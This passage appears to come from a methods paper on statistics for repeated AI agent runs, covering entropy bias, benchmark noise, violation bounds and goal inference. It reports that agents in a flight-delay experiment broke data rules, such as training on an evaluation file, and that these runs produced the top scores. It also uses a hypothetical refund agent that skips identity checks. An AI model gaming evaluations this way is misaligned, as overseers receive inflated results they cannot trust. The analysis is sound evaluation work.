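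The recommended number of attempts varies with the task and with what researchers want to measure. *Number of Trials Necessary to Apply Analysis* recommends at least 12, based on 13 men who pulled with both arms to produce a total force. It also describes an informal study by Latash and colleagues in which the estimates settled after about 20 reaches. *Quantitative analysis of multi-element synergy stabilizing performance* (Freitas, de Freitas and colleagues, 2019) found that four-finger pressing needs 10 to 24 attempts for the two variances but only two to four for the normalised index. For walking, *Recommendation for the minimum number of steps to analyze* (2019) gives 50 steps for each variance and 16 for the index, and suggests 15 to 20 when data are scarce.

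The low run counts for the index are somewhat suspect because the index bunches strong results together near its upper limit, so it can look repeatable without being informative.

### Few runs and a huge number of traces

Studies of agents commonly use five to 30 runs per task. Rabanser and colleagues used five, Mehta used ten, and the Hot Mess study used at least 30. An agent that chooses among ten actions at each of ten steps has ten billion possible traces, so any sample will omit nearly all of them.

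With few runs, the observed entropy is too low on average. For example, an agent with two equally likely routes has an entropy of 1 bit. If a tester runs it twice, there is a 50% chance that both runs take the same route, which gives an observed entropy of 0 bits, and a 50% chance that they take different routes, which gives 1 bit. The average is therefore 0.5 bits. With ten runs, the average rises to 0.92 bits.

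The shortfall is far worse when there are many routes. An agent with 1,024 equally likely routes has an entropy of 10 bits, but ten runs can never show more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. A common correction adds

(K − 1) / (2N ln 2)

bits, where K is the number of different traces observed and N is the number of runs. For the ten refund runs that used routes A, B and C, this adds 0.14 bits to the path entropy and 0.07 to the outcome entropy, so the goal-preserving part rises from 0.80 to 0.87. For the agent with 1,024 routes, it raises 3.32 bits only to 3.97, because K leaves out every route that never appeared.

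Goal-preserving variation will usually look smaller than it is, and the same agent will look more varied over 50 runs than over ten. Comparisons between agents should therefore use the same number of runs for each.

### Noise in agent benchmarks

The success rate is noisy too, even on large benchmarks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) had agents try to fix the 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified ten times in each of 12 configurations, for 60,000 traces in total. The best and worst of the ten scores within a configuration were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. Developers often report improvements of two or three points from a single pass through a benchmark, and these improvements could easily be luck.

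A rule of thumb gives the number of runs each agent needs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference:

runs per agent ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

Bjarnason and colleagues measured a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points. With that much variation, detecting a difference of two points takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting one point takes 36. Each run is a complete pass through all 500 bugs.

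A single task can need even more runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents a program that predicts flight delays and asked them to improve it. The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. They tested six combinations of agent and model, 52 times each. Scores for the same combination typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, which is larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst averages. When they compared two combinations with the same model, using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44 per cent of the time. Telling two agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

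A few attempts are still worthwhile for someone who only wants a good program. Keeping the best of three attempts that followed the rules raised the median score from 0.741 to 0.749. But the best score is a poor summary of an agent's performance. On an expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), two models both had a best score of 0.80 in three runs, and one of them could not repeat it.

#### Resampling runs and tasks

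Mehta used resampling to estimate how often a single run per question would rank models wrongly. The procedure picked one of the ten recorded runs for each question and model, then ranked the four models by their scores. In 29.3 per cent of 10,000 repetitions, the order differed from the order based on all the runs. The models' scores were close, with only 1.5 points between the bottom two, so many of these errors probably just swapped models with adjacent ranks.

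The simulation used the same 200 questions every time, so it does not show how the ranking might change with other questions. A single task can have a large effect. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), one configuration led another by 0.054 on a family of tasks and by 0.300 on one task in that family.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 70 per cent of 200 runs, ten on each of 20 tasks. Treating the runs as 200 independent results gives a standard error (the typical distance between a measured average and the true one) of 3.2 percentage points. But runs of the same task tend to have the same result. If the tasks' true success rates have a variance of 0.12, the remaining variance within tasks is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.12 = 0.09, and the standard error for tasks of this kind is

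√(0.12/20 + 0.09/200) = 0.080

or 8 points. Unlimited runs of the same 20 tasks would reduce it only to 7.7 points, whereas one run on each of 200 tasks would reduce it to 3.2. More tasks are better for estimating average success, but only repeated runs can show how an agent varies within a task.

To get a realistic range, an analyst can draw 20 tasks at random from the 20, allowing repeats, then draw ten runs from each chosen task in the same way and recalculate the result. After several thousand repetitions, the range is the middle 95 per cent of the results. Anyone interested only in these 20 tasks can keep all of them and redraw only the runs. The method works better for success rates than for entropies, because ten runs drawn with repeats include only about 6.5 different originals on average, which lowers the entropy estimate further.

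### Violations that never appeared

If an agent breaks a rule with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no violation in N independent runs is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that N clean runs leave open at 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

If an agent completes 30 runs without a violation, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its violation rate is 9.5 per cent. A refund agent that skips the identity check in one run out of eleven could therefore pass a 30-run test. Getting the limit below 1 per cent takes 299 clean runs. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives nearly the same limits.

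In the flight-delay experiment, 10 of 312 runs (3.2 per cent) broke the rules on data, for example by training on a file meant only for evaluation. Two of the six combinations had no violations in 52 runs each. At the overall rate, a combination would have an 18 per cent chance of no violations in 52 runs, so we would expect about one such result among six combinations by chance. The results are therefore only weak evidence that those two combinations were safer.

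The seven highest scores in the experiment all came from rule-breaking runs, so anyone choosing the winner by score alone would have chosen a violation. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that is safe 99 per cent of the time and catastrophic 1 per cent of the time would have an excellent average.

The limit of 1 per cent also applies only to the kinds of task tested. Suppose an agent always breaks a rule on 5 per cent of tasks and never on the rest. Ten runs on each of 30 randomly chosen tasks make 300 runs, but there is a 21 per cent chance (0.95³⁰) that none of them shows a violation. With one run on each of 300 different tasks, that chance is practically zero.

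### Searching until a goal fits

If an analyst tests 20 candidate goals, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Searching over weighted combinations makes a false match even more likely. For example, an agent might give a 44-dollar refund with a 4-dollar voucher in one run, and a 36-dollar refund with a 9-dollar voucher in another. Five times the refund plus eight times the voucher is 252 in both runs. A formula like this exists for any two runs, so finding one is not evidence of the agent's goal. If a third run has a 40-dollar refund and a 10-dollar voucher, the total is 280, which rules out keeping it constant as the goal.

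The simplest protection against false alarms is to list the candidates before looking at the runs and to require stronger evidence when there are more of them. With 20 candidates, requiring a result that chance would produce at most 0.25 per cent of the time keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent or less.

An analyst without a good list of candidate goals can search for a goal in one half of the runs and test it on the other half. The second half can serve as a test only once, so if the goal fails and the analyst adjusts it, the adjusted goal needs new runs. If the claim also covers other tasks, the two halves should contain different tasks.

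Comparing the result with shuffled data shows how often chance alone would produce it. In the voucher case, the refund and the voucher added up to 48 dollars in all four runs. There are 24 ways to pair the four refunds with the four vouchers, and only the actual pairing gives a constant total. If the analyst had chosen in advance to test the total, the probability of this result by chance would be 1/24, or about 4 per cent. But one other pairing makes the difference between refund and voucher constant. An analyst who would have accepted any weighted combination must also count that pairing, which doubles the probability to about 8 per cent. The analyst must therefore run the same search on every shuffle as on the real data.

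Shuffling also shows that chance could easily produce the 0.17 bits that the first lookup seemed to explain in the ten refund runs. Of the 45 ways to choose which two runs went wrong, 21 would give at least that much.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka label each result as planned or noticed afterwards, and one case shows why this is useful. They noticed afterwards that switching to a larger model helped an agent called pi more than twice as much as it helped two others. The difference was statistically significant on the original test flights. On flights from a later year, pi still gained more, but the difference was no longer clear.

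### Runs that affect one another

These calculations assume that one run does not affect another. An agent with a memory can break this assumption. If it records in run 1 that opening the customer record first worked, it may do the same in the next 29 runs. The 30 traces will look very consistent, but they contain little more information than the first one. Agents that can read one another's work may copy it or deliberately try something else, and the latter makes them look more varied than they would if each worked alone.

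A standard formula gives a rough idea of the loss. If runs come in batches of size m, and results within a batch have a correlation of ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are copies), then N runs are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Thirty runs in three batches of ten, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth about 5.5. Thirty clean runs of this kind would not come close to ruling out a violation rate of 10 per cent.

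The environment can also make runs depend on each other. If run 1 refunds 40 dollars and nobody resets the database, run 2 starts with an order that the shop has already refunded. Mehta avoided this by giving the agents a fixed set of passages to search.

Testers can't control other changes, because companies that host models can update their software or reroute requests at any time. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran the larger model a day after the smaller one, so a change in the service could have contributed to the difference. They found no drift between the first and second halves of the larger model's runs, and an earlier comparison with overlapping runs showed a similar gain. Mixing the two models' runs in random order would have removed most of the doubt.

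### Errors in the success check

More runs do not fix a faulty success check. If a check wrongly fails 5 per cent of correct refunds, an agent that is always right will appear to have an outcome entropy of 0.29 bits, and more runs will only make this false estimate more precise.

Scoring errors can reverse a finding. In Mehta's study, the scoring rejected some correct answers, which made consistent routes look worse than varied ones on the hardest questions for three of the four models. Under a more tolerant rule, all four models did better with consistent routes, by 9 to 16 percentage points.

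Checks for violations produce both false positives and false negatives. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka traced how every delivered program used its data and read each flagged case. They cleared seven, though one was borderline. A simpler screen, which compared two of a run's scores, would have rejected two runs that followed the rules and missed two that had trained on the evaluation file.

Reading only the flagged runs finds false alarms but not missed violations, so a tester should also read a random sample of the unflagged runs. If a language model judges the runs and misses one violation in five, 300 runs with no detected violation are consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 1.2 per cent, rather than 1 per cent.

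### A protocol for repeated runs

No one has validated a complete procedure for splitting the variation in agents' runs, but these precautions suggest an order of work.

1. **State the goals.** Before looking at any runs, write down the intended goal, at least one rival, and the success check for each. For the refund agent, the rivals might be "refund what the policy allows" and "refund what the customer asks for".
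2. **Choose the variables.** Decide which differences between traces count, and make sure that the quantity in each goal is free to vary.
3. **Run the agent.** Restore the environment and clear the agent's memory before each run, and alternate between agents or conditions in random order. The 15 to 20 attempts common in motor studies are a reasonable start for each task, but a claim about rare violations needs hundreds of runs across many tasks.
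4. **Split the variation.** For each candidate goal, report the success rate and average error alongside the two kinds of variation. Resample tasks and runs to get a range, and use shuffled data to see what chance would produce.
5. **Disturb the task.** Change something that would lead the remaining candidate goals to different results, such as having the customer ask for 48 dollars when the policy allows 40. Include undisturbed runs for comparison.
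6. **Test on fresh runs.** Write down what the surviving goal predicts, then check it once on new runs, including tasks that played no part in choosing it.
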